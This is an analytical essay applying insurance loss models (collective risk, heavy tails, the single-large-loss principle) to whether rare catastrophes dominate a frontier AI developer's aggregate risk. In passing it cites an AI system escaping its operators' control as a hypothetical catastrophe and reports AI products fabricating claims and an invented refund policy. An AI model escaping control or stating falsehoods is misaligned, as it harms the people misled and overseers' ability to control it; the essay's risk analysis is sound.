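# Whether rare catastrophic incidents dominate a frontier AI developer's aggregate risk

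## The loss model and the argument that rare catastrophes dominate

A company's aggregate risk is the risk in its total losses over a period, usually a year. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, causes or enables many losses of ordinary size, including those from false statements about people and firms, bad advice, damaged software, and the lawsuits that follow. One of its models might also someday contribute to a disaster. Insurers, regulators and the developers themselves have reason to ask whether ordinary losses or disasters make up most of the total, because spending to reduce one may do little to reduce the other.

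The argument that rare disasters matter most comes from insurance mathematics. It uses a simple model of yearly losses and holds only if several premises about those losses are true.

### Moderate and catastrophic losses

California defined "frontier developer" in law in 2025, in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The act places further duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Familiar companies that build such models include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

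The act also sets a threshold for catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Deciding what counts as a single incident is harder than it looks. Harms below that threshold are moderate, though they can be very large for the people who suffer them.

A lawsuit against Google is an example of a moderate loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI search feature fabricated claims about it, costing it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by insurers and AI researchers, along with a growing number of wrongful-death suits that they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, 140 percent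 more than in 2024.

Trout and colleagues consider hypothetical catastrophes, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. They put losses from such events above $50 billion, a level at which they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover. For comparison, they put US losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion in today's money and those from COVID-19 at $20 trillion. One $50 billion incident would equal 2,500 losses of $20 million each.

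### Frequency, severity and the yearly total

Actuaries have a standard way to put both kinds of loss into one sum. The collective risk model, as the textbook chapter *Aggregate Loss Models* presents it, starts from two unknowns. The first is the number of incidents in the period, N, and its probability distribution is the frequency. The second is the size of each loss, X, and its distribution is the severity. The aggregate loss is then

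S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

with S equal to zero in a year without incidents. The period is short, typically one year, in the version that Dickson (2010), in *The collective risk model*, teaches.

The expected value of S takes two steps. If a year has exactly n incidents, the expected total is n times the average loss. Averaging that over all the values n might take gives

E[S] = E[N] · E[X].

A developer with 400 incidents a year on average, at an average of $2 million, has an expected aggregate loss of $800 million.

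Two assumptions stand behind the model. Given the number of incidents, the severities are independent of one another and follow one common distribution. The number of incidents is in turn independent of their sizes. *Collective risk models with FGM dependence* (2022), a paper on what happens without these assumptions, describes full independence as the classical definition. The formula for the mean is fairly forgiving here, because it survives dependence among the severities so long as the count carries no information about the sizes. The formula for the spread is less forgiving:

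Var(S) = E[N] · Var(X) + Var(N) · (E[X])².

N is often assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, which describes incidents that arrive independently at a constant average rate. The variance then reduces to E[N] · E[X²], so each loss contributes in proportion to its square.

Two developers can have the same expected annual loss but very different variation around it. Suppose Developer A has the 400 incidents above, each costing exactly $2 million, while Developer B has no moderate incidents but has an $80 billion incident once in a hundred years, on average. Both have an expected aggregate loss of $800 million a year. With Poisson frequencies, A's yearly total has a standard deviation of $40 million, so A can predict its losses fairly accurately. B's standard deviation is $8 billion, two hundred times as much, and B loses nothing in about ninety-nine years out of a hundred.

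Frequency and severity can also move in different directions over time, and there are some signs that they have. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, built an index of publicly known incidents with frontier AI. The index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of the systems grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. The data are noisy, and the study warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. Over roughly the same years, the worst individual losses appear to have grown, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

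In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply the model to AI catastrophes, treating their total cost as the sum of a Poisson number of independent losses drawn from one distribution. They call the model simplistic and point out that specifying a distribution of losses requires some idea of what could go wrong, a requirement that insurers of houses or cars seldom have to think about. They argue that, for frontier AI, many of the relevant events have never happened and nobody has thought of them.

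Whether a firm survives its yearly losses depends on its surplus, the money it has available to absorb them. Ruin occurs when accumulated losses exhaust the surplus. The classical model of ruin describes an insurer that starts with a reserve, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims as they arrive. The same accounting applies to a developer, with revenue in place of premiums. Because income only adds to the surplus, ruin can occur only at the moment of a claim, as *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal* (2016) notes in its application to insurance. An incident therefore always triggers ruin, even when a firm fails after thousands of small losses, so this result does not yet show whether the last incident caused most of the damage.

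Suppose A and B each start with a surplus of $10 billion and set aside $1 billion a year for losses. A's surplus grows by about $200 million a year and is in little danger. B's surplus grows by the full $1 billion a year, but B would need seventy years without an incident before it could survive one.

### The developer's loss and society's loss

S can stand for either the total loss that falls on the developer or the total loss that its activity causes to everyone. Trout and colleagues divide the developer's loss into first-party losses, meaning damage to the firm's own systems, data, operations or reputation, and legal liability to business partners, customers or members of the public who sue. The total for everyone includes harm to people who never sue, and costs that fall on other firms or on the state.

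Risk managers use some definitions of risk that centre on the organisation and others that centre on harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for using the second definition for AI because the risk extends beyond the developer to society at large. The second definition suits both papers' focus on safety, but an insurer or a chief financial officer would have good reason to start with the first.

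The developer's loss and the total loss differ most in the largest incidents. If a developer with $10 billion became liable for a disaster on the scale of 11 September, at $150 billion, it would lose $10 billion and others would bear the remaining $140 billion. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets can't cover its liabilities. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists this among the things that weaken a firm's incentive to take care, because it caps what the firm can lose. The prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that governments will need their own estimates of the possible losses if the public ends up paying for part of them.

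The developer's losses and society's losses also differ in smaller cases. When the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline bore the loss because it had to honour the discount. AI developers, meanwhile, face copyright claims over their training data that run to billions of dollars. A settlement of that size is a very large loss to the developer, but much of it is a transfer to authors and publishers, so society loses less than the developer does. The incidents that dominate the developer's losses may therefore not be the ones that dominate society's.

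### The argument in numbered premises

Trout and colleagues write that if little effort goes into controlling the worst outcomes, losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, and improbable but severe events would then dominate the expected loss. They are mainly concerned with an insurer that covers many firms that build on or use AI. The argument below applies their reasoning to a single developer and spells out the steps.

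1. Severities are heavy-tailed: as the size of a loss grows, its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that enormous losses stay within reach.
2. Incidents are independent. The size of one says nothing about the size of the others, or about how many there will be.
3. The surplus is fixed. The developer has a given reserve and a steady income, and neither responds to the losses.
4. Therefore, when a year's aggregate loss is very large, or when ruin occurs, one incident almost always accounts for it.
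5. Therefore risk management should concentrate on that one incident.

The first half of step 4, about a very large annual loss, uses only premises 1 and 2. The second half, about ruin, also needs premise 3, because a firm can fail without an enormous loss if its reserve shrinks or its income dries up after a run of smaller ones.

Premise 1 does not follow from the collective risk model, which allows any distribution of severities. The simplest distribution that Carpenter and colleagues mention, the exponential, is not heavy-tailed and so would not support step 4.

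The argument also needs a condition that the five lines leave out, which is that the number of incidents has a lighter tail than their severities. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, study the opposite case, where the number of claims has the heavier tail. They show that, under certain conditions, one can replace every claim size with the average without changing the probability of a very large total, in the limit. That probability then depends on the number of claims and hardly at all on their individual sizes. For example, 200,000 claims of $50,000 each in one year would cost a developer $10 billion, even though no single claim was large.

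The move from step 4 to step 5 is different in kind because it goes from where large losses come from to what someone should do about them. It therefore needs a further claim about what precautions can achieve and what they cost. In the economic theory that Trout sets out, the level of care is efficient when one more unit of precaution costs as much as the social benefit it brings. Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe risk management as a way to allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk. That ranking can differ from a ranking of the risks themselves.

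Suppose a developer faces both streams of loss from the earlier comparison, 400 moderate incidents a year and a 1 percent annual chance of an $80 billion catastrophe, and has $10 million to spend on reducing them. If that sum would prevent one moderate incident in twenty, it would save $40 million a year in expectation. If it would instead lower the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would save $8 million, and the moderate incidents would be the better target even though the catastrophe accounts for nearly every terrible year. But if it would lower the chance to 0.9 percent, it would save $80 million, and the catastrophe would be the better target. (Someone who fears ruin beyond its cost in money would put more weight on the catastrophe in both cases.) Premises 1 to 3 don't establish which of these reductions $10 million can buy. The better target also depends on whose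 losses are counted. For a developer that can pay no more than $10 billion, the cut to 0.9 percent is worth only $10 million a year.

Each step leaves a question open. The following sections address these questions in order, and the last one, "What the whole supports", returns to step 5.

| Step | Open question | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Of which quantity must the rare incident supply the larger part? | Four meanings of "dominate" |
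| 1 | What do heavy tails imply for a sum of losses? | Heavy tails and the single large loss |
| 1 | Do losses from AI have such tails? | Whether losses from AI incidents are heavy-tailed |
| 4 | How much do the many smaller harms add up to? | Accumulated moderate harms |
| 2 | Can one fault produce many losses, and is the result one incident or many? | Shared causes and what counts as one incident |
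| 2 | How does the total behave when losses occur together? | Adding up dependent losses |
| 3 | Does the surplus stay put while losses accumulate? | Ruin when the surplus is fixed and when it moves |
| 4 and 5 | What changes when the developer cannot pay in full? | Losses larger than the developer can pay |

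## Four meanings of "dominate"

People often shorten step 4 of the argument to the claim that rare catastrophes dominate a developer's risk, which is ambiguous. In a single paragraph on losses from AI agents, Trout and colleagues move from expected loss to variance, and then to the size of the largest loss. They note that higher variance forces insurers to hold much more capital even when the expected loss stays the same. They add that diversification fails once a single loss can dwarf everything else an insurer covers, because each new policy then adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. Rare catastrophes can dominate a developer's losses in one of these senses but not the others.

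To keep them apart, split the year's aggregate loss S into M, the total from moderate incidents, and C, the total from catastrophic ones. Catastrophic incidents can dominate in four senses:

1. Expected loss: E[C] is more than half of E[S].
2. Variance: Var(C) is more than half of Var(S), which equals Var(M) + Var(C) when M and C are independent.
3. Tail probability: in most of the years in which S passes some high level, M alone would have stayed below it.
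4. Ruin: when losses exhaust the developer's surplus, the incident that exhausts it is usually a catastrophic one.

Expected loss matters most to someone who bears the losses of many developers over many years, because good and bad years average out. An insurer deciding how much capital to hold cares more about the variance or the tail probability. The developer's owners and creditors have the most reason to worry about ruin.

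### An illustrative book of losses

As an illustration, suppose a developer faces an average of 10,000 moderate incidents a year, each costing $100,000, and a 1 in 50 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The number of moderate incidents each year follows a Poisson distribution and is independent of whether the catastrophe occurs.

The moderate incidents have an expected cost of $1 billion a year and the catastrophe $2 billion, so the catastrophe accounts for two-thirds of the expected loss.

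The catastrophe's share of the variance is far larger. The total loss from moderate incidents has a variance of 10,000 × ($100,000)², so its standard deviation is $10 million. The loss from a catastrophe with annual probability p has a variance of p(1 − p) × ($100 billion)², so its standard deviation is $14 billion when p is 1 in 50. At that probability, the catastrophe's variance is about two million times that of all the moderate incidents together.

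Whether the catastrophe dominates the tail probability depends on the level chosen. Moderate incidents alone would have to cost ten times their average to reach $10 billion. That is 900 standard deviations above the average and will not happen in this model, so the total passes $10 billion only because of the catastrophe, in 2 percent of years. At $1.01 billion, one standard deviation above the moderate average, ordinary variation in the number of moderate incidents takes the total past the level in about 16 percent of years, and the catastrophe does so in 2 percent. At $1.03 billion, the catastrophe already accounts for more than 90 percent of cases.

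Ruin depends on the developer's finances as well as its losses. Suppose it starts with a surplus of $10 billion and sets aside $1.2 billion a year for losses. After paying for the moderate incidents, it adds $200 million a year to the surplus, so the surplus would take about 450 years to reach $100 billion. Any catastrophe before then would ruin the developer, and the chance of one in the first ten years is 18 percent. The moderate incidents have practically no chance of ruining it.

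So the catastrophe dominates in all four senses when its probability is 1 in 50. If the probability is 1 in 200 and everything else stays the same, the catastrophe no longer dominates the expected loss.

| Sense | Catastrophe 1 in 50 | Catastrophe 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2 billion of $3 billion (67%) | $0.5 billion of $1.5 billion (33%) |
| Variance | 99.99995% from the catastrophe | 99.9998% from the catastrophe |
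| Tail probability, at $10 billion | 2% a year, all from the catastrophe | 0.5% a year, all from the catastrophe |
| Ruin within ten years | 18%, all from the catastrophe | 5%, all from the catastrophe |

The catastrophe and the moderate incidents contribute equally to the expected loss when the catastrophe's probability is 1 in 100. They contribute equally to the variance when it is about 1 in 100 million. Between those two probabilities, the catastrophe supplies most of the variance but less than half of the expected loss. That range includes many of the probabilities that people might seriously propose for an AI disaster, so two analysts could agree on every number and still disagree about whether catastrophes dominate.

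Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 should use the average, 1 in 80. The expected cost of the catastrophe is then $1.25 billion a year, or 56 percent of the total. Most of that $1.25 billion comes from the possibility that the probability is 1 in 50.

The tail probability can also mislead a planner who picks one level in advance. Many risk managers look at the loss a firm should expect to exceed once in a hundred years. In this book, that loss is about $101 billion if the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 50, but only about $1.03 billion if the probability is 1 in 200, because the catastrophe is then too rare to show up at that level. In the second case, a firm that planned for the one-in-a-hundred-year loss would make almost no provision for the event that supplies nearly all its variance.

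Ruin can also have a different main cause from the variance and the tail probability. If the developer could set aside only $500 million a year, its moderate losses would exhaust the $10 billion surplus in about twenty years. The chance of a catastrophe within that time is 33 percent if its annual probability is 1 in 50 and 10 percent if it is 1 in 200, so in both cases the developer would more often fail through accumulated moderate losses. The lower income would not change the distribution of losses, so the variance and the tail probability would stay the same.

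Whether catastrophes dominate expected loss also depends on whose losses are counted. The worst case Trout and colleagues describe is a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damages. They think it could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after the September 11 attacks. If the full cost to society were $3 trillion and the annual probability were 1 in 200, the catastrophe's expected cost would be $15 billion a year. That would be 94 percent of the total expected loss, unless the moderate incidents also had large indirect costs.

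### How much of the expected loss the largest incidents carry

The book has only two sizes of loss, so moderate and catastrophic losses are easy to separate. When losses come in every size, it is more useful to measure the share of expected loss that comes from the largest 1 percent of incidents, or more generally from the largest fraction q. Statisticians call this share the quantile contribution, and *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) applies the term to quantities such as income, risk and emissions.

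The share has a simple formula when severities follow a Pareto distribution, the basic example of a power law. Every loss is at least some minimum m, and the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The tail index α must be above 1 for the expected loss to be finite. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the share by finding the threshold h that a fraction q of losses exceed. Setting (m/h)^α equal to q gives

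h = m · q^(−1/α).

The losses above h contribute the following amount to the average loss:

∫ₕ^∞ x · α m^α x^(−α−1) dx = α/(α − 1) · m^α · h^(1−α).

With h = m, the same expression gives the average of all losses, αm/(α − 1). Dividing the first amount by the second leaves (h/m)^(1−α), and substituting for h gives

share of the largest fraction q = q^(1−1/α).

The largest 1 percent of losses account for 66 percent of the expected loss when α is 1.1, but only 22 percent when α is 1.5, 10 percent when it is 2, and 4.6 percent when it is 3. Under the 80/20 rule, a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) notes that this holds exactly when α is ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16. At that value, the largest 1 percent account for 53 percent. All these distributions are heavy-tailed, but the largest 1 percent of losses account for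 most of the expected loss only when α is below about 1.18.

A power law's exponent can describe either the probability density or the tail, and confusing the two can turn a finite expected loss into an infinite one. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail index, α. Its figure of 2.1 for American wealth therefore means an α of 1.1, at which the richest fifth hold about 86 percent of the wealth. The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes an imaginary fire insurer that earns $2.5 million a month and faces claims of about N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. The essay concludes that the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity. That would be correct if 1.5 were the exponent of the density, making α 0.5. But if claims exceed N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, α is 1.5 and the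 average is finite. With a minimum of $1 million in claims a month, the average would be $3 million, and the insurer would lose half a million dollars a month. A commenter on the essay added that real policies have limits, which rule out an infinite loss whatever the exponent.

When α really is 1 or less and nothing caps the losses, the formula does not apply. Newman shows that the share of the total from any top fraction of losses, however small, approaches 100 percent as the number of losses grows. In his example of American surnames, which have an α of about 0.9, roughly three-quarters of the population have one of the most common 1 percent of names.

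The formula also gives the largest incidents' share of the variance. When incident frequency is Poisson, that share depends on the squares of the losses, and the square of a Pareto loss is itself Pareto with a tail index of α/2. When α is 2.2, the largest 1 percent of losses therefore contribute 66 percent of the variance but only 8 percent of the expected loss. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or below. At an α of 1.5, for example, the variance is infinite even though the smaller 99 percent of incidents contribute 78 percent of the expected loss.

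### Heavy tails and concentration

The exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, makes a useful comparison. Its largest fraction q of losses begins at h = −μ ln q, where μ is the average loss. Losses above any threshold exceed it by μ on average, so the average loss in the top fraction is h + μ. Multiplying by q and dividing by μ gives a share of

q(1 − ln q),

which is about 5.6 percent for the largest 1 percent. A Pareto distribution with an α of 3 puts only 4.6 percent there. The heavy-tailed distribution is the less concentrated of the two.

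Further out in the tail, the two shares are about equal for the largest one in 300 losses, and the Pareto share is nearly seven times the exponential one for the largest one in a million. Whether a tail is heavy depends only on very large losses, which may be too rare to account for much of the expected loss. The single-large-loss principle, the theorem behind step 4, also concerns these extreme losses. It holds for a Pareto distribution with an α of 3 as well as 1.1, so it can't establish that large incidents account for most of the expected loss.

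The share also depends on the smaller losses. In a Pareto distribution with an α of 3, every loss is at least m and the average is 1.5m, so the minimum makes up two-thirds of the average. Subtracting m from every loss leaves the tail index unchanged but raises the share of the largest 1 percent from 4.6 to about 12 percent. Taleb and Douady give a formula for the share when losses follow a power law only above some cut-off. The formula uses the overall average and the scale of the tail as well as α, so an analyst who knows only α cannot calculate the share.

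Measuring the share directly can understate it. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1, in which the largest 1 percent of losses carry 66 percent of the expected total. The measured share averaged 49 percent in samples of 10,000 losses and only 61 percent in samples of 100 million. A very large loss adds to the total as well as to the top 1 percent, so it raises the measured share less and less as it grows. A developer that recorded 10,000 incidents in a year would therefore tend to find less concentration than there is. Pooling several developers' records would tend to give a higher figure than averaging the shares measured at each one.

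Uncertainty about α also raises the share of expected loss that comes from the largest incidents. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, and the average loss is the same in both cases, the largest 1 percent of incidents account for about 30 percent of the expected loss, compared with 22 percent if α is known to be 1.5.

### Baumann's question and the reply

Researchers who want to reduce future suffering have debated a similar question. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann asks whether they should focus on preventing the worst futures or look for strategies that do some good across many futures. Future suffering is very different from a developer's losses, but both questions depend on how much of the expected total comes from the worst outcomes.

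Baumann offers several tests for whether extreme outcomes dominate. One is whether the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for more than half of the expected suffering, and another is whether the worst 5 percent account for more than 80 percent. A third is whether the Gini coefficient is at least 0.75. This measure of inequality is 0 when every outcome is equally bad and approaches 1 when a tiny fraction of outcomes accounts for nearly all the suffering. All of these tests concern expected loss, and he admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary.

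For a Pareto distribution the Gini coefficient is 1/(2α − 1), and for an exponential it is 1/2. Baumann also considers the lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the Gini coefficient is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2. The table lists these values beside the shares of the largest losses.

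| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Share of largest 1% | Share of largest 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 4.3% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 43% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 0.3% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% | 4.6% |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.33 | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.20 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to the largest losses. It is almost the same for the first two distributions, but the largest 0.01 percent of losses make up ten times as much of the total in the Pareto distribution as in the other. Baumann's tests can also give different results for the same distribution. A Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1 passes the tests based on the Gini coefficient and the worst 1 percent of losses, but fails the one based on the worst 5 percent, which make up 76 percent of the total.

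For the book of losses, measuring the catastrophe's share of the expected loss directly is more informative than applying the same tests to whole years ranked from best to worst. At a probability of 1 in 50, the catastrophe accounts for two-thirds of the expected loss, but the worst 1 percent of years account for 34 percent, well short of half. This is because catastrophes occur in 2 percent of years, and the worst 1 percent includes only half of those. At 1 in 200, the worst 1 percent of years again account for 34 percent, although the expected loss from the catastrophe has fallen by three-quarters.

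Baumann concludes that highly concentrated distributions are not especially common but do occur. He considers the evidence fairly strong that war deaths are heavy-tailed, and he thinks it plausible but not obvious that people should therefore focus on the worst wars. He finds it unclear whether the worst crimes or the more numerous lesser ones do more harm overall. He recommends spending a significant part of resources on the worst cases, if people can do something about them, and the rest on other outcomes.

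The online analysis *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses records of conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, adjusted by rough guesses for the many deaths missing from the early centuries. The worst 22 percent of years account for 76 percent of the expected damage, which is close to the 80/20 rule. The summary describes the damage as very concentrated in the most severe conflicts, because 98.8 percent of it comes from years in which at least 0.01 percent of the world's population died. That figure makes the damage look more concentrated than it is, since about three-quarters of all the years meet that threshold.

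Magnus Vinding took up Baumann's question in *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2020), where s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale. Vinding argues that a fat-tailed (heavy-tailed) distribution need not mean that one or a few sources account for most of the expected harm. The highest-earning 1 percent of Americans received only about 6 percent of total income in 2019, and the top 20 percent received about half. Wealth was more concentrated, but the richest 1 percent still held only 35 percent of it in 2007. He does think such distributions justify paying less attention to the bottom of the distribution, since the poorest 60 percent held less than 5 percent of the wealth.

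Vinding also distinguishes a small share of cases from a small number of cases. In a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words account for half of all word occurrences. They are only 0.27 percent of the different words in the collection, but that is still 135 words to deal with if each needs separate treatment. Likewise, if a developer has 10,000 incidents, the largest 1 percent is 100 incidents, which may have little in common.

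Step 4 is about one incident, so a claim about the largest 1 percent is not enough to support it. Step 5 also assumes that risk managers can identify that incident in advance and concentrate on it. In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, the author says that rare events are usually difficult because they are numerous and varied, so fixing one does little about the others. He makes an exception for risks to human survival, where he thinks the size of the individual event is what matters.

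The illustrative book shows how much the variety matters. Suppose the 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe is the sum of twenty unrelated dangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in losses. The results for all four senses would hardly change, but eliminating any one danger would cut only $100 million from the $2 billion in expected annual catastrophe losses. A general precaution that made all twenty 5 percent less likely would save just as much, without requiring the developer to predict which one would occur.

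## Heavy tails and the single large loss

Step 4 of the argument relies on the single-large-loss principle, a theorem about sums of independent losses. The theorem requires a slightly stronger assumption than the heavy tails in premise 1, and it is exact only in the limit as the total loss grows without bound. Its implications for a developer depend on which heavy-tailed distribution the losses follow and how far above the average the total in question is.

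### Three classes of distribution

Hazra (2011), in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, gives the formal definition of a heavy tail. A loss X is heavy-tailed if

E[e^(sX)] = ∞ for every s > 0.

The factor e^(sX) grows exponentially with the loss, so its average can be finite only if the probability of large losses falls at least exponentially. An exponentially distributed loss with average μ is not heavy-tailed, because the average of e^(sX) is finite whenever s is below 1/μ.

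Subexponential distributions are a class within the heavy-tailed ones. A loss is subexponential if, for any number n of independent losses with the same distribution,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ~ n · P(X > x),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as x grows. If this holds for two losses, it holds for any number.

Power-law distributions, which mathematicians call regularly varying, are a narrower class again. As x grows, they satisfy

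P(X > tx) / P(X > x) → t^(−α) for every t > 0,

where α is the tail index. The Pareto distribution satisfies this exactly at every level above its minimum. When α is 1.5, a Pareto loss that has passed some level has a 35 percent chance of passing double that level, however high the level is.

The lognormal distribution is subexponential but not a power law. Suppose losses are lognormal with σ equal to 2 and an average of $2 million. A loss above $100 million then has a 31 percent chance of exceeding $200 million, but one above $10 billion has only a 14 percent chance of exceeding $20 billion. The chance of doubling keeps falling towards zero as losses grow. The Weibull distribution, P(X > x) = e^(−x^a), behaves similarly when a is between 0 and 1.

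A few heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (Beck, Blath and Scheutzow, 2015) mentions one, the Peter-and-Paul distribution. In millions of dollars, the loss is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. A single loss exceeds $1,024 million with probability 1 in 1,024. Two losses together exceed that amount whenever either is at least $1,024 million, which has a probability of almost 4 in 1,024, about twice what the definition of subexponential requires.

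This failure is mild, since one loss still makes up nearly all of such a total. Beck and colleagues define a wider class that includes the Peter-and-Paul distribution and requires only that, when the total passes a high level, the largest loss almost always comes within some fixed distance of that level. *On the structure of a class of distributions* (Xu, Scheutzow and colleagues, 2014) describes a heavy-tailed distribution that falls outside even this class, with ever longer gaps between the possible losses. Strictly, premise 1 should require subexponential losses. This makes little practical difference, because the Pareto, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull distributions are all subexponential.

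### Why one loss accounts for a very large total

The largest of n independent losses exceeds x with probability 1 − (1 − P(X > x))ⁿ, which is close to n · P(X > x) when x is large. Combining this with the definition of a subexponential loss gives the single-large-loss principle:

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ~ n · P(X > x) ~ P(largest > x).

The factor n appears because any one of the n losses could be the large one, as *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* explains. The total is at least as large as the largest loss. If both are equally likely to pass x, then almost every time the total passes x, a single loss has passed x on its own. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, contrast this with the more familiar way to reach an extreme total, in which many small deviations happen to point in the same direction.

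Hazra's proof for two power-law losses shows why. Suppose each loss is Pareto with an α of 1.5 and a minimum of $1 million. The probability that at least one loss exceeds $1 billion is about 63 in a million, so the total exceeds $1 billion with at least that probability. For the total to exceed $1 billion, either at least one loss must exceed $900 million, which has a probability of about 74 in a million, or both must exceed $100 million, which has a probability of only 1 in a million. The probability that the total exceeds $1 billion therefore lies between 63 and 75 in a million.

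These bounds get closer together at higher loss levels. The probability that both losses are sizeable is the square of a small number, so it shrinks much faster than the probability that one of them is enormous. The proof can then use a narrower margin than the 10 percent between $900 million and $1 billion.

Exponential losses behave quite differently. For two independent exponential losses that average $1 million each, with x in millions,

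P(sum > x) = (1 + x)e^(−x),

while the largest exceeds x with probability 2e^(−x) − e^(−2x), or nearly 2e^(−x). For a total above $20 million, the ratio of the second probability to the first is 2/21. In about nine cases out of ten, the total passes $20 million although neither loss does.

Every way of splitting a given total between two exponential losses is equally likely. If the total is s, the split into y and s − y has density e^(−y) · e^(−(s−y)), which equals e^(−s) whatever y is. The larger loss therefore averages only three-quarters of the total, and a large total usually comes from two sizeable losses.

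When losses have heavy tails, a large total is much less likely to be split evenly between two losses than to come mostly from one. With the Weibull tail P(X > x) = e^(−√x), where x is again in millions of dollars, the probability that one loss exceeds $100 million is 45 in a million. The probability that two losses both exceed $50 million is 0.7 in a million. For the exponential losses, these two probabilities are equal.

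However, the exponential is only an approximate dividing line. Beck and colleagues show that their wider class includes a light-tailed loss with density proportional to e^(−x)/(1 + x²). When the sum of two such losses is very large, one of them still accounts for all but a bounded part of it.

For a developer, the number of incidents in a year is also random. If it is Poisson with mean λ, the principle becomes

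P(S > x) ~ λ · P(X > x).

The result also holds for other distributions of the number of incidents, N, if their tails are light enough. For subexponential losses, it is enough that the average of (1 + ε)^N is finite for some ε above zero, which is true of the Poisson distribution for every ε. This condition makes precise the requirement that the five-line argument left out, that the number of incidents have a lighter tail than their sizes.

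### How large the total must be

The principle doesn't specify how large x has to be before the approximation is good. The developer in the earlier example averages 400 incidents a year, with an average loss of $2 million, so its expected annual total is $800 million. If the losses instead vary in size, following a Pareto distribution with an α of 3, the formula λ · P(X > x) gives a chance of about one in a million that the total exceeds $1 billion.

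That estimate is far too low, because ordinary incidents already supply about $800 million. A single loss of $200 million would bring the total to $1 billion. When the average loss μ is finite, a better approximation for n losses takes this into account:

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n · P(X > x − (n − 1)μ).

For a Poisson number of losses, Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012), in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*, derive the corresponding formula,

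P(S > x) ≈ λ · P(X > x − λμ).

This puts the chance of a total above $1 billion at about 120 in a million, which is 125 times the first estimate. At $10 billion the correction adds 28 percent. The percentage correction tends to zero as the level rises, because shifting a very high level by a fixed amount makes almost no proportional difference to the probability that a subexponential loss exceeds it.

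The correction also changes how to read step 4. In a very bad year, one incident accounts for most of the excess over the expected total, and that excess may be much less than the total itself. The expected total in this example is $800 million, so when losses only just pass $1 billion, the large incident typically costs around $200 million, a fifth of the year's losses. For one incident to make up more than half, the total must usually exceed $1.6 billion, twice its expected value.

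When the year's total is closer to its expected value, even the excess comes from many ordinary losses adding up. In this example, the total has a standard deviation of $46 million. By the normal approximation, ordinary variation takes it past $900 million in about 1.5 percent of years, which is sixteen times the probability the formula gives for a single large loss doing so. At $1 billion, a single large loss is about sixteen times as likely as ordinary variation to be the cause. The two are about equally likely near $960 million, three and a half standard deviations above the mean.

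Vezzani and colleagues describe the same split in physics, where the central limit theorem applies to the middle of the distribution and a single large jump accounts for the far tail. The region where one jump is enough to explain a large total is called the big-jump domain. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* studies where this region begins, which depends on the subexponential distribution.

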